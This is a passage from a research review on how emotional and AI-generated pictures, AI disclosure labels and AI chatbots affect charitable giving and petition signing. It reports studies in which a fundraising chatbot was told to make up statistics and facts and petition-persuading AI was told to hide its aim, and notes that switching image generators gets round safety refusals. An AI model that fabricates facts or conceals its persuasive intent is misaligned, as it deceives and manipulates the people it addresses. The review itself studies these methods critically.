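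Other research suggests that two minutes isn't a general requirement. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, a study of YouTube, reviewed a decade of *PNAS* experiments that showed people material such as videos, texts or images and then measured their opinions or decisions. The median exposure was 101 seconds. In one of these experiments, by Tappin and colleagues, videos averaging 52 seconds changed attitudes to immigration and welfare.

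The effects of the images don't clearly depend on clip length either. The Fox pictures raised negative emotions somewhat more in the short clips than in the long ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The results suggest that pictures can affect emotions within 30 seconds, but they don't show that the effect fades as people watch for longer.

Even the short clips were unlike a social media feed, because participants were paid to watch them. Wittenberg and colleagues also made sure that people could and would watch. In their first experiment, about 42% of those who consented failed the technical checks, which included questions about a test clip. Ensuring that people watch makes the comparison of video with text cleaner, but it removes one of the main advantages video might have outside a survey, its ability to stop people scrolling.

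Suppose a charity's video appears in 1,000 people's feeds and 200 of them stop to watch, while the same appeal as text appears in another 1,000 people's feeds and only 50 stop to read. If one in ten of those who stop donates, the video brings in 20 donors and the text brings in five. A paid survey in which everyone watches or reads to the end would show no difference between the two. Wittenberg and colleagues raise this possibility, but none of these experiments tests it. Testing it would take a field experiment that counts everyone the appeal reached, including those who scrolled past.

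### What a matched comparison can isolate

A picture and a text can never match perfectly. A caption can say that a hungry girl is standing beside a well, but a photograph also shows roughly how old she is, how thin her arms are, what she is wearing and whether she is looking at the camera. A researcher can add these details to the text, as Wittenberg and colleagues did in their transcripts, but this makes it longer and duller than anything a charity would publish. They acknowledge that a well-written article might have persuaded people better than a transcript, which would make video's real advantage even smaller than the one they measured.

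The mismatch also makes it harder to call the remaining effect of a video "noninformational". Viewers can judge how confident a speaker is from their tone, and a child's thin arms are evidence of hunger. If a photograph raises more money than a description, donors may have learned something from it that the description left out, so the extra money doesn't show that the photograph bypassed their reasoning.

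Comparing media is useful for deciding whether a charity would do better with this video or this text, but finding out what an emotional picture adds requires a comparison within one medium. *Soundtracking Policy* (2026) did this with sound, by adding background music to social media videos of homelessness and immigration arrests. The music made viewers more emotional and the videos more credible, depending on the subject, but the study found no effect on support for policies. The footage was identical with and without the music, so the music must have caused the difference in viewers' reactions.

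Researchers can rarely make such a clean change to a still picture. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether tears raise donations and collects a hundred pictures of crying children and a hundred of children who aren't crying. Toddlers make up 80% of the first set but 20% of the second. If pictures of toddlers raise $3 each, pictures of older children raise $2, and tears make no difference, the crying set will average $2.80 and the other $2.20. The researcher would wrongly attribute the 60-cent difference to tears. Randomly assigning participants doesn't prevent this, because it balances the people in each group, not the pictures they see.

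Ben-Michael and Branson (2026), in *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments*, state the problem formally. Let φ stand for the features that the researcher wants to hold fixed, such as the child's age and the setting. Let μ(1, φ) be the average donation for crying pictures with those features, and μ(0, φ) the average for pictures with the same features but no tears. The effect is then:

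effect = average over φ of [μ(1, φ) − μ(0, φ)]

In the example, the researcher would compare crying toddlers with other toddlers, and crying older children with other older children. Both differences are zero, so the estimated effect is zero too. Tears might matter more on a toddler than on a teenager, so the average effect depends on which mix of pictures the researcher wants to draw conclusions about.

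The choice of φ involves a compromise. If φ includes every detail of a picture, it includes the tears, so no crying picture will have a counterpart without tears to compare it with. If φ leaves out something that affects donations, such as the colour of the light, the estimated effect of tears may include the effect of that feature. With random assignment, a researcher can say that one set of pictures raised more money than the other, but attributing the difference to tears requires a further assumption about everything outside φ.

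One solution is to make a few pictures that are as alike as possible. Ben-Michael and Branson describe an experiment that used four professionally produced videos of a crime, varying the race of the victim and perpetrator while keeping details such as the location the same. This improves *internal validity*, the confidence that the feature of interest caused the difference. It can weaken *external validity*, how well the result applies to other material, because peculiarities of those four videos may have affected the outcome. Ben-Michael and Branson propose generating a large pool of pictures with AI, or drawing them from a database, and then sampling so that the two sets resemble each other on φ.

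*A Methodological Framework for AI-Assisted Image Stimulus Design* (2026) reports that image generators change other details each time they generate a picture, often in ways that are hard to notice. Separately generated pictures of the same girl with and without tears would therefore differ in more than the tears. Choosing pictures from existing databases also failed to keep those details constant. Editing only the feature of interest in one starting picture worked substantially better, though it did not remove every unintended difference. Small and Verrochi's photographs of the same two children also kept age and appearance constant, but their results may depend partly on those particular faces.

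## AI-made pictures in charity appeals

The charity experiments described so far used photographs of real people. A charity can now use AI to generate a picture of a hungry child instead. People may respond differently to such a picture because it looks different from a photograph, or because they know or suspect that AI made it. Researchers need to separate these two causes, partly because a dishonest fundraiser can avoid the second by not labeling the picture as AI-made.

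### Emotional strength compared with photographs

The most thorough comparison comes from psychologists who wanted new pictures for laboratory research on emotion. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Affective Images*, Behnke, Kłoskowski and colleagues (2026) took 284 pictures that had produced strong reactions, and 78 neutral ones, from databases tested by earlier researchers. They had a chatbot, mainly ChatGPT, write a prompt describing each picture, and fed the prompts to image generators such as Midjourney and Freepik. They then corrected the results, often because a hand or face had come out wrong. They also added pictures based on their own ideas, and made versions that changed the culture, sex or age of the people shown. In all, they tested 847 AI pictures.

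In six studies, 2,470 people from 58 countries rated the pictures. The comparison with existing pictures, nearly all of them photographs, comes from the first study, which had 589 participants. Each participant saw 12 database pictures and 12 AI pictures generated from descriptions of them. They saw each picture for four seconds and rated how strongly they felt each of 12 emotions, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

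On average, the AI pictures produced the intended emotion about as strongly as the originals (4.75 against 4.67). The results for individual emotions were less even:

| Intended emotion | Existing pictures | AI pictures | Difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 5.17 | 4.96 | −0.10 |
| Anger | 5.06 | 4.80 | −0.14 |
| Disgust | 5.39 | 5.10 | −0.14 |
| Fear | 4.66 | 4.76 | 0.05 |
| Nurturant love | 4.39 | 4.70 | 0.15 |
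| Awe | 4.59 | 4.97 | 0.20 |
| Amusement | 4.53 | 5.08 | 0.29 |

All of these differences except the one for fear are statistically significant. The AI pictures also roughly equalled the originals for joy, excitement, craving, attachment love and neutral scenes. A picture of a hungry child is presumably meant to evoke both sadness and nurturant love, the tenderness people feel towards someone who needs care. The AI pictures did slightly worse than the originals on sadness and slightly better on nurturant love.

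The sadness gap in the table is very small, at a fifth of a point. Behnke and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures, asked which had affected them more, and estimated that the smallest difference in sadness people notice is about a third of a point. There were only 96 database pictures in total, or about eight per emotion if they were evenly spread, so a couple of weak AI pictures could account for much of the gap.

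The gap is probably due to image generators' safety filters, which blocked visible injuries and, early on, milder scenes such as street fights or violence against children. The researchers could make stronger pictures with some newer, less strict generators. So the sadness score partly reflects what companies allowed between April 2024 and August 2025, when the team made its pictures. A tester who stopped at the first refusal would underestimate what a determined fundraiser could get by switching to another generator.

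Two of the other comparisons bear on charity appeals. In one study, 360 people rated versions of the same scenes showing a child, an adult or an older person. Sad scenes scored 5.06 with a child and 4.85 with an adult or an older person, but across all emotions the person's age made no clear difference. In two more studies, with 1,001 people in total, pictures adapted to the viewer's own part of the world produced the intended emotion only slightly more strongly than pictures adapted to another (4.70 against 4.61). This is discouraging for anyone hoping to gain much by tailoring pictures to viewers, although a region such as Asia is a far broader category than a personal detail such as having grandchildren. Behnke told the news site PsyPost that future pictures might be tailored to individuals (Dolan 2026, *AI can generate images that are just as effective*).

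None of these studies measured donations. People looked at a picture for a few seconds with no appeal beside it. Moche and colleagues found that details about a child could change readers' feelings without raising the amount they said they would give. The ratings do establish that AI pictures evoke emotion, so if these pictures raise less money than photographs, weak emotion is probably not the main reason.

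### Realism and belief

A generated picture can also affect what people believe. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025), Guo, Zhong and Hu showed 212 Americans 40 headlines with pictures. Half were true headlines with real news photographs. The other half were false headlines that the researchers wrote to fit AI pictures from a Reddit forum. They covered animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange events, and no picture was labeled.

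Participants first rated how realistic and how surprising each picture was, then saw the headline and rated how much evidence the picture gave for it. Afterwards they saw every pair again and rated how much they believed the headline. On scales from 0 to 10, belief in a false headline was 0.36 points higher for each extra point of realism and 0.29 points higher for each extra point of evidence.

These are correlations, because Guo, Zhong and Hu didn't show the same headline with a realistic picture to some people and an unrealistic one to others. Perhaps the realistic pictures tended to show ordinary scenes, and the headlines written for them were easier to believe anyway. The evidence ratings are even harder to interpret, because people gave them after reading the headline, and those who already found it plausible may have rated the picture higher. The study also can't compare AI pictures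 with photographs, since every AI picture came with a false headline and every photograph with a true one.

A second group of 150 people rated how much they believed the headlines without judging the pictures first. They believed the false headlines somewhat more than the main group did (4.41 versus 4.14) and the true ones about equally. The comparison is only suggestive because Guo, Zhong and Hu recruited this group separately. Still, asking people whether a picture looks real may make them more careful, so a test that asks this first may not measure how they would have reacted on their own.

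When participants learned which headlines were false, their average belief in those headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13 and no longer depended on how realistic the picture had looked. Corrections therefore seem to work whether or not the picture is convincing. But this was an easy test, because participants were told to base their answers on the corrections they had just read. A correction also helps less if donors see it after they have given money.

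### Whether the label or the picture reduces giving

*Effect of disclosing AI-generated content on prosocial advertising evaluation* (Baek, Kim and Kim, 2024) reports three experiments on AI labels, which tell viewers that a picture or text was made with AI. In the third, which measured donations, 180 Americans saw an appeal for the wildlife charity WWF with a picture made by the image generator DALL·E 3. One group read that AI had generated the picture, and the other read that it was by a professional wildlife photographer. Participants then decided how much of a $2 bonus to give to WWF, knowing that only a few of them would receive the bonus.

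People who saw the AI label offered $1.20 on average, compared with $1.61 for those who saw the photographer's credit. Both groups saw an AI picture, so the picture can't explain the difference. But no group saw the appeal without either, so the AI label may have lowered donations, the photographer's credit may have raised them, or both.

The photographer's credit was also false. It misled people about the picture's origin just before they decided, and it raised about a third more money than telling them the truth did. If that result is right, it shows on a small scale why a charity might be tempted to hide its use of AI.

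There are reasons to doubt the result. It was only just significant (*p* = .046), and with about 90 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.42 or more. Baek and colleagues also report impossible standard deviations of $1.32 and $1.35. Amounts between $0 and $2 can't have a standard deviation much above $1, which occurs when half the group gives nothing and the other half gives the full $2. The significance test roughly fits the impossible figures, so the mistake is probably more than a misprint in two numbers.

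Their first experiment made a cleaner comparison but measured only attitudes. They showed 226 people a charity advert with an AI picture of the person in need, with either an AI label or no credit. The label lowered the advert's credibility from 4.19 to 3.56 on a seven-point scale, and people's attitude to it from 3.85 to 3.33. So the label by itself seems to make people think somewhat less of an advert.

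An AI label may lower an advert's credibility more for some viewers than for others. The second experiment had 360 participants and used the same two credits as the donation study, AI or a photographer. Participants who thought of AI as machine-like rated the advert's credibility at 4.24 with the AI label and 5.62 with the photographer credit. The gap was much smaller among those who thought of AI as more human-like (5.22 against 5.82).

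Baek and colleagues argue that labels reduce giving because they make an advert less credible. In the donation experiment, people who found the advert less credible gave less, and once the analysis accounted for credibility, the label had no further effect. But the researchers didn't vary credibility directly, and they asked about it just before asking for money, which may have influenced how much people gave.

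They also cite an earlier study of charity adverts by Arango, Singaraju and Niininen (2023), which measured how much people intended to give, not how much they gave. People who knew that AI had generated an advert intended to give less. The researchers attributed this to people feeling less empathy and expecting to feel less guilty. Both explanations could be true, since someone may doubt the charity and also feel little for a child they know isn't real.

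Researchers have to vary both the picture and its label to separate their effects. Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, did this by showing professional-looking portraits to 817 American adults. They chose stock photographs of 12 people and used an app to generate a new portrait of each person. They labelled both the real and the generated portraits sometimes as AI-made and sometimes as the work of a professional photographer.

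Participants rated the AI portraits higher in quality than the real photographs, but they rated any portrait lower when it was labelled as AI. On average, neither the portrait's origin nor its label changed how trustworthy or likeable the person seemed. In an exploratory analysis, people who said they knew little about AI rated both the picture and the person lower when they saw the AI label, while people who said they knew more rated both higher.

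An AI label might still change how donors see a child in a charity appeal. The portraits in this experiment showed real people, and the label meant only that someone had polished their appearance. In an appeal, the same label may mean that the child doesn't exist. The data are also from December 2023, when viewers were less used to AI pictures and the pictures were worse.

Research on commercial advertising also suggests that AI-made pictures and their labels can have opposite effects. *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, published by The Decoder, describes a study in which adverts generated entirely by AI produced stronger emotional engagement, but labelling them reduced clicks by nearly a third. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes a Copenhagen Business School study in which people were less willing to like or share posts labelled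 as AI-made, with the largest drop for emotional posts. That is a bad sign for labelled famine appeals, although donating, unlike liking a post, costs money.

Not every test finds a loss. EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn’t the problem for most consumers* reports that the research company MediaScience tried four kinds of AI label on video adverts with 900 Americans. None of the labels significantly reduced how much people liked the advert, their attitude to the brand or how often they chose it. If each person saw one version and the groups were equal, each group had about 180 people. That is enough to reliably detect effects of about *d* = 0.30, but the test could have missed a smaller loss. Viewers may also have overlooked some labels. Long and colleagues point out that people often miss subtle disclaimers on retouched photographs.

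An AI label may matter more when it seems to contradict the message. Chang-Won Choi and Robert Magee, advertising researchers at the University of Mississippi, argue that people accept AI more readily when they can see why a campaign needed it. *Ole Miss Study Explores Why Some AI Ads Fail While Others Succeed* (2026) describes how Coca-Cola pleased customers with a tool that let them make their own art with its logo, but people mocked its AI-made Christmas commercial. Choi and Magee warn that an AI-generated picture of a hurt or hungry child can leave people feeling tricked.

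The university describes how people react to such adverts but doesn't say how much they give. Feeling tricked could plausibly reduce donations, as Kang and colleagues suggested when sad faces made viewers suspicious of a charity. But Magee expects the discomfort to fade as AI becomes familiar, much as audiences stopped objecting to computer graphics in films. If so, any estimate of how much an AI label reduces donations will go out of date.

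If AI-made pictures reduce donations, the label disclosing them is more likely to be the cause than the pictures themselves, because people rate unlabelled AI pictures about as highly as photographs, or higher. This conclusion is based on experiments on emotion, portraits and commercial adverts, and on one small donation study about wildlife. None of them varied both the picture and the label in an appeal for a child and measured donations.

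### Comments on charities' AI pictures

For the report *Artificial Authenticity*, David Girling and Deborah Adesina of the University of East Anglia collected 171 AI-generated images from the campaigns of 17 organisations, including Amnesty International, Plan International and the World Health Organization. According to a summary of the report, *When charities use AI images, the public stops talking about the cause* (2026), poverty was the most common theme, with 51 images, many of them showing children. Nearly 70% of the images imitated photographs, and 85% had a caption identifying them as AI-made.

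Girling and Adesina also read more than 400 public comments on the campaigns. Of these, 141 were about the ethics of AI or whether the images were authentic, 122 were about how well the images were made, and only 80 discussed the cause. Commenters complained even when pictures had captions, and when a charity left the caption off, they tried to work out whether the picture was artificial. WWF Denmark drew criticism for promoting sustainability with a technology that uses a lot of energy.

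This is useful evidence about what a charity's social media staff will have to deal with, but the report did not measure donations. Suppose 100,000 people see an AI picture of a hungry child, 400 of them leave comments, most of them hostile, and 300 donate. A photograph might have drawn 50 friendly comments and also 300 donors. The comments would make the AI picture look like a failure even though it raised just as much. Conversely, if an AI picture put off a hundred donors and none of them commented, the loss would not show up in the comments.

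Few viewers comment, and those who do probably have stronger opinions than the rest. The count also lacks a control group, so it doesn't show how many comments would have been about the cause if the same charities had posted photographs, which people also criticise. Nor do the complaints about captioned pictures show that captions are useless, since there might have been more complaints without them.

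Engagement and approval can even move in opposite directions. On the *JAR Inside the Research Podcast*, from the Journal of Advertising Research, Sara Hanson, Jeffrey Carlson and Heather Pressler discuss four studies in which obviously AI-made adverts got more likes and longer comments but gave people a worse opinion of the advert. Sørensen reports the opposite for engagement, so it's unclear whether labels raise or lower it. To find out how AI pictures affect giving, a charity would have to send an AI picture to a randomly chosen half of its mailing list and a photograph to the other half, then compare what each half gave.

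Hostile comments could still reduce donations indirectly if later viewers read them and lose trust in the charity. This is plausible, but testing it would also require an experiment.

A serious argument for AI pictures, despite the complaints, is that they avoid photographing a starving child for a campaign, which can be exploitative and invade the child's privacy. However, donors often want a picture that proves something happened to someone, and a generated image can't do that. A charity can honestly use a generated image as an illustration if it is clearly labelled, but using one without a label deceives donors, even though it protects real children.

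A generated picture can still misrepresent the people it is meant to represent. When Behnke and colleagues asked researchers from different regions to check their pictures, some objected that the African pictures too often emphasised poverty. Girling and Adesina suggest that charities let local communities write the prompts and approve the results. That could make the pictures more accurate and less demeaning, but it would also cost more, and charities chose generated pictures partly because they were cheap.

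### Suspicion of genuine appeals

As convincing fakes become common, people may also stop believing real appeals. Novak (2025), in *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People*, describes Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. In May 2025 he posted a photograph of himself asking for help. Users of the social network Bluesky noticed two odd words on his blanket, "pealistic" and "spfcation", which looked like the garbled lettering that image generators often produce. A pseudonymous account with more than 20,000 followers led the accusations that he was AI-generated.

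Ismail posted more photographs and a video of the blanket, which his mother had bought at a market before the war, but the accusations continued. Novak's publication, Gizmodo, confirmed that he was real by checking his Palestinian identity papers and holding a video call in which he walked around the room and showed the view from his window. The crowdfunding site GoFundMe said it had also verified his campaign. The person behind the Bluesky account took the accusation down but remained sceptical and refused to give Gizmodo a real name.

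Garbled lettering also appears on real objects, though it was reasonable to notice it. The same accuser had doubted another photograph from Gaza because a woman's sandal read "HAPPY LUCKY rlorE DNUI", but the sandals were real too. The accuser offered a good explanation for such mistakes: people whose feeds are half synthetic pictures start to assume the same proportion everywhere.

An example with invented numbers shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose 20% of AI pictures contain garbled lettering, compared with 1% of real photographs. If 500 of 1,000 appeals are fake, about 100 fake ones and five real ones will have odd lettering, so a viewer who treats it as a sign of a fake will nearly always be right. If only 20 of the 1,000 are fake, about four fake appeals and ten real ones will have odd lettering, and the same viewer will be wrong more often than right. As image generators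 get better at spelling, viewers who rely on this clue will catch even fewer fakes, but they will still doubt real people whose blankets are badly printed.

It is hard to know how much money a false accusation costs someone like Ismail, because people who decide not to give usually don't say so. He could prove his identity to a journalist and a crowdfunding company, but someone deciding whether to send ten dollars can't ask every stranger for identity papers and a video call, and scrolling past is much easier.

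## A donation chatbot that showed pictures

In *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose*, Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI-generated pictures helped a chatbot raise money for charity. The 344 participants came from the EU and the UK, and all had given to charity before. The researchers expected a happy picture to increase donations, but people who saw no picture offered the most.

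### The chatbot, the pictures and the request

Each participant chatted for three minutes with "Alex", a fundraising chatbot built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Alex asked for donations to the Wildlife Horizons Foundation, a charity the researchers had invented so that nobody would already have an opinion of it. Alex was optimistic with half the participants, talking about how well wildlife could recover, and pessimistic with the other half, talking about how bad things would get without donations.

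The researchers told both versions to make up statistics, names and facts when they had none. Alex could count as manipulative for that reason under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, with or without a picture. The instruction was the same in every group, so it can't explain the differences between them.

Before the chat, a pop-up window showed a third of the participants a happy picture and another third a sad one. The rest went straight to the chat. The researchers made both pictures with the image generator Midjourney v6.1, asking for the style of *National Geographic* photographers. The prompt for the happy picture described a well-fed polar bear on clean snow with two playful cubs. The prompt for the sad picture described a starving, dirty bear in muddy, melting snow full of rubbish, with cubs "crying with begging eyes". In a separate test, 50 people rated how positive or negative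 the pictures were on a nine-point scale. The happy picture scored 8.79 and the sad one 1.65.

Alex didn't make or choose the pictures, its instructions didn't mention them, and participants closed the window before the conversation began.

The donation question began "Imagine you have €10 to spare" and asked people to set a slider to the amount they would give. A second question asked them to divide another imaginary €10 between Alex's charity and their own favourite. No real money was involved in either. The questions about trust in Alex and empathy with the charity's cause came afterwards, so they couldn't have affected the amounts. Everyone had also answered questions before the chat about their general empathy, views on AI and past giving. Those questions may have changed how much people said they would give, but they were the same in every group.

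### Donations, trust and empathy

These are the average gifts to Alex's charity in euros, worked out from the study's regression results:

| Picture | Optimistic Alex | Pessimistic Alex | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 5.27 | 5.77 |
| Happy | 5.24 | 5.12 | 5.18 |
| Sad | 4.76 | 4.07 | 4.41 |

Only the difference between no picture and the sad picture was statistically significant (*p* = .01). The result for the happy picture fell in between, and its differences from the other two could easily be due to chance. When people divided the second €10 between two charities, the pictures made no significant difference.

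The pictures didn't change how much people trusted Alex, but they did affect what Genç and colleagues call situational empathy. It was highest among people who saw no picture, though again only the difference between them and people who saw the sad picture was significant. The name is a little misleading, because only one of the five statements in the published questionnaire is about feeling sorry for animals. The other four are about understanding the charity or its organisers. People who saw the starving bear may have felt as much pity as the others but found it harder to identify with the charity.

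Genç and colleagues argue that lower empathy explains the lower donations. In their analysis, seeing either picture reduced the average gift by €0.97, and empathy accounted for €0.47 of that. But people rated their situational empathy after choosing an amount, and someone who has just given very little may report less empathy to be consistent with that choice.

Alex's attitude had almost the opposite pattern of effects. People trusted the optimistic version more, felt closer to it, and thought it more competent and less risky. They also gave it more, an average of €5.42 compared with €4.82, but the difference wasn't significant (*p* = .08). Genç and colleagues suggest that people may judge whether an AI is trustworthy separately from deciding whether to do what it asks.

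### The smallest effects the study could detect

The null result for attitude is weaker than it sounds. Rearranging the earlier sample-size formula gives the smallest effect that a study can reliably detect with *n* people per group:

*d* = 2.80 × √(2/*n*)

With 344 people split into two groups of 172, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect was about 0.30 standard deviations. This figure fits the comparison of attitudes, which had groups of 173 and 171. Gifts had a standard deviation of about €3.60, so the study could reliably detect a difference of about €1.10 between the two versions of Alex. The observed difference was €0.60, which could be real even though it was not statistically significant.

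The picture groups were smaller, with 114 or 115 people each, which raises the smallest detectable effect to 0.37. The researchers compared three pairs of groups, so they used a stricter threshold for significance, which raises the smallest detectable effect to about 0.43, or roughly €1.50. The study was even less able to tell whether a picture works better with one attitude than the other, because it could only detect a difference of about €2.70 or more, which is over half the average gift.

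The difference between no picture and the sad picture was €1.36 (about *d* = 0.38), with a rough 95% confidence interval of €0.40 to €2.30. If that were the true effect, a study like this would fail to detect it roughly three times in ten. Small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate effects, so the published estimate is probably too large.

The results are fairly good evidence that these two pictures didn't increase gifts by much, at least when the money is imaginary. By the same rough calculation, the happy picture could have raised gifts by at most about €0.35, and the sad picture probably didn't raise them at all.

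### Why the pictures might have lowered donations

Distraction isn't a very convincing explanation. The pop-up had gone by the time Alex wrote its first message, so the picture wasn't competing with the conversation. Even if people kept thinking about the starving cubs, it's hard to see why that would make them less generous to wildlife. Genç and colleagues also suggest that people without a picture imagined the animals and became more involved, but the study didn't test this.

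The pop-up itself may have annoyed people, since only those shown a picture had a window to close. Showing the others a neutral picture in the same kind of window would have ruled this out. It would also have let the study measure the added effect of an emotional image.

There is only mild evidence against the explanation that people gave less because the pictures looked artificial. The happy picture was rated more artificial in the test with 50 people, but people who saw the sad one donated the least. However, about 25 people rated each picture, and the difference in ratings wasn't significant. Adding a group that saw a real photograph of a polar bear would have tested the explanation better. Genç and colleagues also wonder whether people are tired of seeing polar bears in environmental campaigns, but the happy picture showed polar bears too.

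They also suggest *reactance*, in which people resist when they sense that someone is trying to influence them. This fits the order of the gifts, since the starving bear is the more obvious attempt to play on emotions. It also fits Kang and colleagues' finding that sad faces made people suspicious of charities. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with a political chatbot, found that telling people the chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive.

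But Alex was openly asking for money in every group, so people learned little new about its aims from the picture. The questionnaire had no question about feeling manipulated, and the pictures changed neither people's trust in Alex nor how risky they thought it was. They may have blamed the researchers, rather than Alex, for the pop-up. Genç and colleagues' main evidence for reactance is that, among people who talked to the pessimistic Alex, those who had seen the sad picture used fewer sad words than those who had seen no picture. The people who saw it may have been resisting, or they may have had less to say about sadness afterwards.

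Another possibility is a mismatch between the picture and the words. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Donors give more when photos and words match in emotional tone* advises charities not to combine a sad image with a positive message. In the Alex study, however, the sad picture matched the pessimistic chatbot, and that pairing produced the lowest average gift.

The remaining explanation is chance, which is harder to dismiss than a *p*-value of .01 suggests, because the researchers tested the pictures against many outcomes and the second donation question didn't confirm the result of the first. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, also shows how unstable such differences can be. In that study, 360 people each talked to one of eight text-only versions of a GPT-4o fundraiser, again for an invented wildlife charity and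 with imaginary money. This time the pessimistic versions raised slightly more (*p* = .05), although people trusted them less. The participants were older on average and the chatbot's instructions had changed, so the reversal might be real. A simpler explanation is that the chatbot's attitude made little difference in either study.

The follow-up didn't use pictures, so it can't show whether the picture result would also reverse. Chance seems at least as good an explanation as reactance, and it could also have made a small dislike of the sad picture look larger than it was.

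### Whether the result applies to current models

GPT-4o and Midjourney v6.1 both date from 2024, and much better models have since replaced them. How much this matters depends on why the pictures failed. If they looked artificial, a newer image generator could fix the problem. If people felt someone was trying to manipulate their emotions, a more realistic picture of a starving bear might not help and could make things worse.

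The way the study used its models limits it more than their age does. Everyone in a picture group saw the same image, and Alex couldn't refer to it. A current multimodal model could ask which animals someone cares about, generate a picture of one during the conversation, and try another if the person still hesitated. The study doesn't test whether that would work, but it suggests that just adding an emotional AI picture to a fundraising chatbot doesn't reliably raise more money.

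### Later experiments with pictures, voices and faces

Later researchers have tested parts of this combination. *Assessing the Persuasive Effect of AI-Generated Image Support of Arguments* (2026) matched pictures to words more carefully. People first picked the best AI-generated image for each AI-written argument on five controversial topics. A second study compared the arguments with and without their images. The images seemed to make the arguments more persuasive on some topics than on others. But the study compared how persuasive people found the arguments, which may differ from how much they changed their minds, and it didn't involve a conversation.

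*MMPersuade* (2025) includes 450 scenarios and more than 62,000 images for conversations in which an AI persuader uses pictures and videos. The targets are other AI models, so the results can't show how people would respond. The design would still be useful with human participants because one condition replaces the picture with a caption. Comparing responses to the picture and the caption would help separate the effect of seeing a picture from the effect of the information in it.

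The closest test of a talking face involved people's retirement-age selves instead of charity. In *Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025), 92 people spent about seven minutes talking to an AI version of themselves several decades older. It appeared as text, a voice, or a realistic, aged version of their face that spoke. A control group talked to a neutral voice chatbot. All three versions made people feel more connected to their future selves than the control did, with no significant differences between the three. People who saw the face had the largest gain in how vividly they imagined their future selves, but only by a small margin.

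If the four groups were equal, each had 23 people, enough to reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.83 or more. The study could therefore have missed a considerable advantage from using a face. People may also react differently to their own aged face than to the face of a stranger asking for money.

A similarly small study tested voice. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people debated aloud with an AI that answered in a synthetic voice, and they changed their opinions more than a control group did. They could also read a transcript during the conversation, so it's unclear whether the voice added anything.

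In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied what a chatbot could do with information from a person's body. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. The researchers deliberately gave the chatbot no face, because people would have reacted to a face as well as to the arguments. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received the person's heart rate and pupil size, either secretly or openly. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of the conversations with this information and 26% of those without it.

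The sensor measurements may not fully explain why the chatbot was more persuasive, because it received them along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Those instructions alone could have made it more persuasive. If the measurements do help, a fundraising model could use them to find out which picture had affected someone, even if the person said nothing about it.

Talking avatars of people in need already exist. 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* describes a conversation with Amina, an AI avatar that plays a Sudanese refugee in a camp in Chad. The avatar described fleeing violence in her home town in June 2023. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Eduardo Albrecht, 2025) explores using such characters in humanitarian work but does not examine whether they persuade people. If Amina asked for donations, the appeal would combine a face, a conversation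 and an invented victim. None of these experiments has tested all three together.

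## AI fundraisers and petition campaigners that used only text

Emotional pictures make an AI more persuasive only if they add to what it can already do with words. Everyone in the experiment with Alex and the polar bears talked to the chatbot, so nobody knows how much the conversation alone raised. Larger experiments have compared AI persuaders that used only text with a control group, using real petitions and small amounts of real money.

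### Signing real petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments by Kobi Hackenburg, Luke Hewitt and colleagues, with 14,779 adults in the UK. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of eight real petitions, about issues such as nuclear disarmament, the treatment of pigs and child poverty. An AI model then tried to persuade the person to sign, and was told not to reveal this aim. The control group instead chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. Conversations lasted about seven minutes, and the researchers debriefed everyone at the end.

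To sign, people had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (roughly one extra signature for every eight people) and 19.7 in the second (roughly one for every five).

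The effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, people could donate part of a bonus of 50p to £4 to the organisation, and those who had talked to a persuasive AI gave 8p more on average. They could also click a screen up to 100 times to raise 3p per click. The AI persuaded them to make 2.3 more clicks, but this effect was no longer significant without the child poverty petition. In the second experiment, people were 6.1 points more likely to direct 25p to the petition's organisation instead of an alternative.

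The second experiment also compared eight persuasion strategies, with about 1,000 people for each:

| Strategy | What the AI tried to do | Rise in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among all the others | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person through increasingly specific promises | 20.6 |
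| Emotional activation | Stir empathy and outrage with vivid imagery | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how doing nothing would feel | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information about impact | Show what individual actions achieve | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | Give facts and expert findings | 16.2 |

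The average across all eight strategies was 19.7 points, so the four reported only as a range must have averaged about 19. Emotional activation is the closest of the eight to a sad photograph, because it tries to make the reader picture someone's suffering. It clearly worked, but it did at most 4.4 points better than a plain account of the facts, and it did worse than helping people make a plan. With about 1,000 people per strategy, each signing rate has a margin of error of up to three points, so the order of neighbouring strategies could easily be due to chance.

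### Changing opinions and changing behaviour

The AI also changed people's opinions, raising support for the petitions by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. But the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of AI model and prompt type in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on opinions and on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation is significantly different from zero. Providing information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures.

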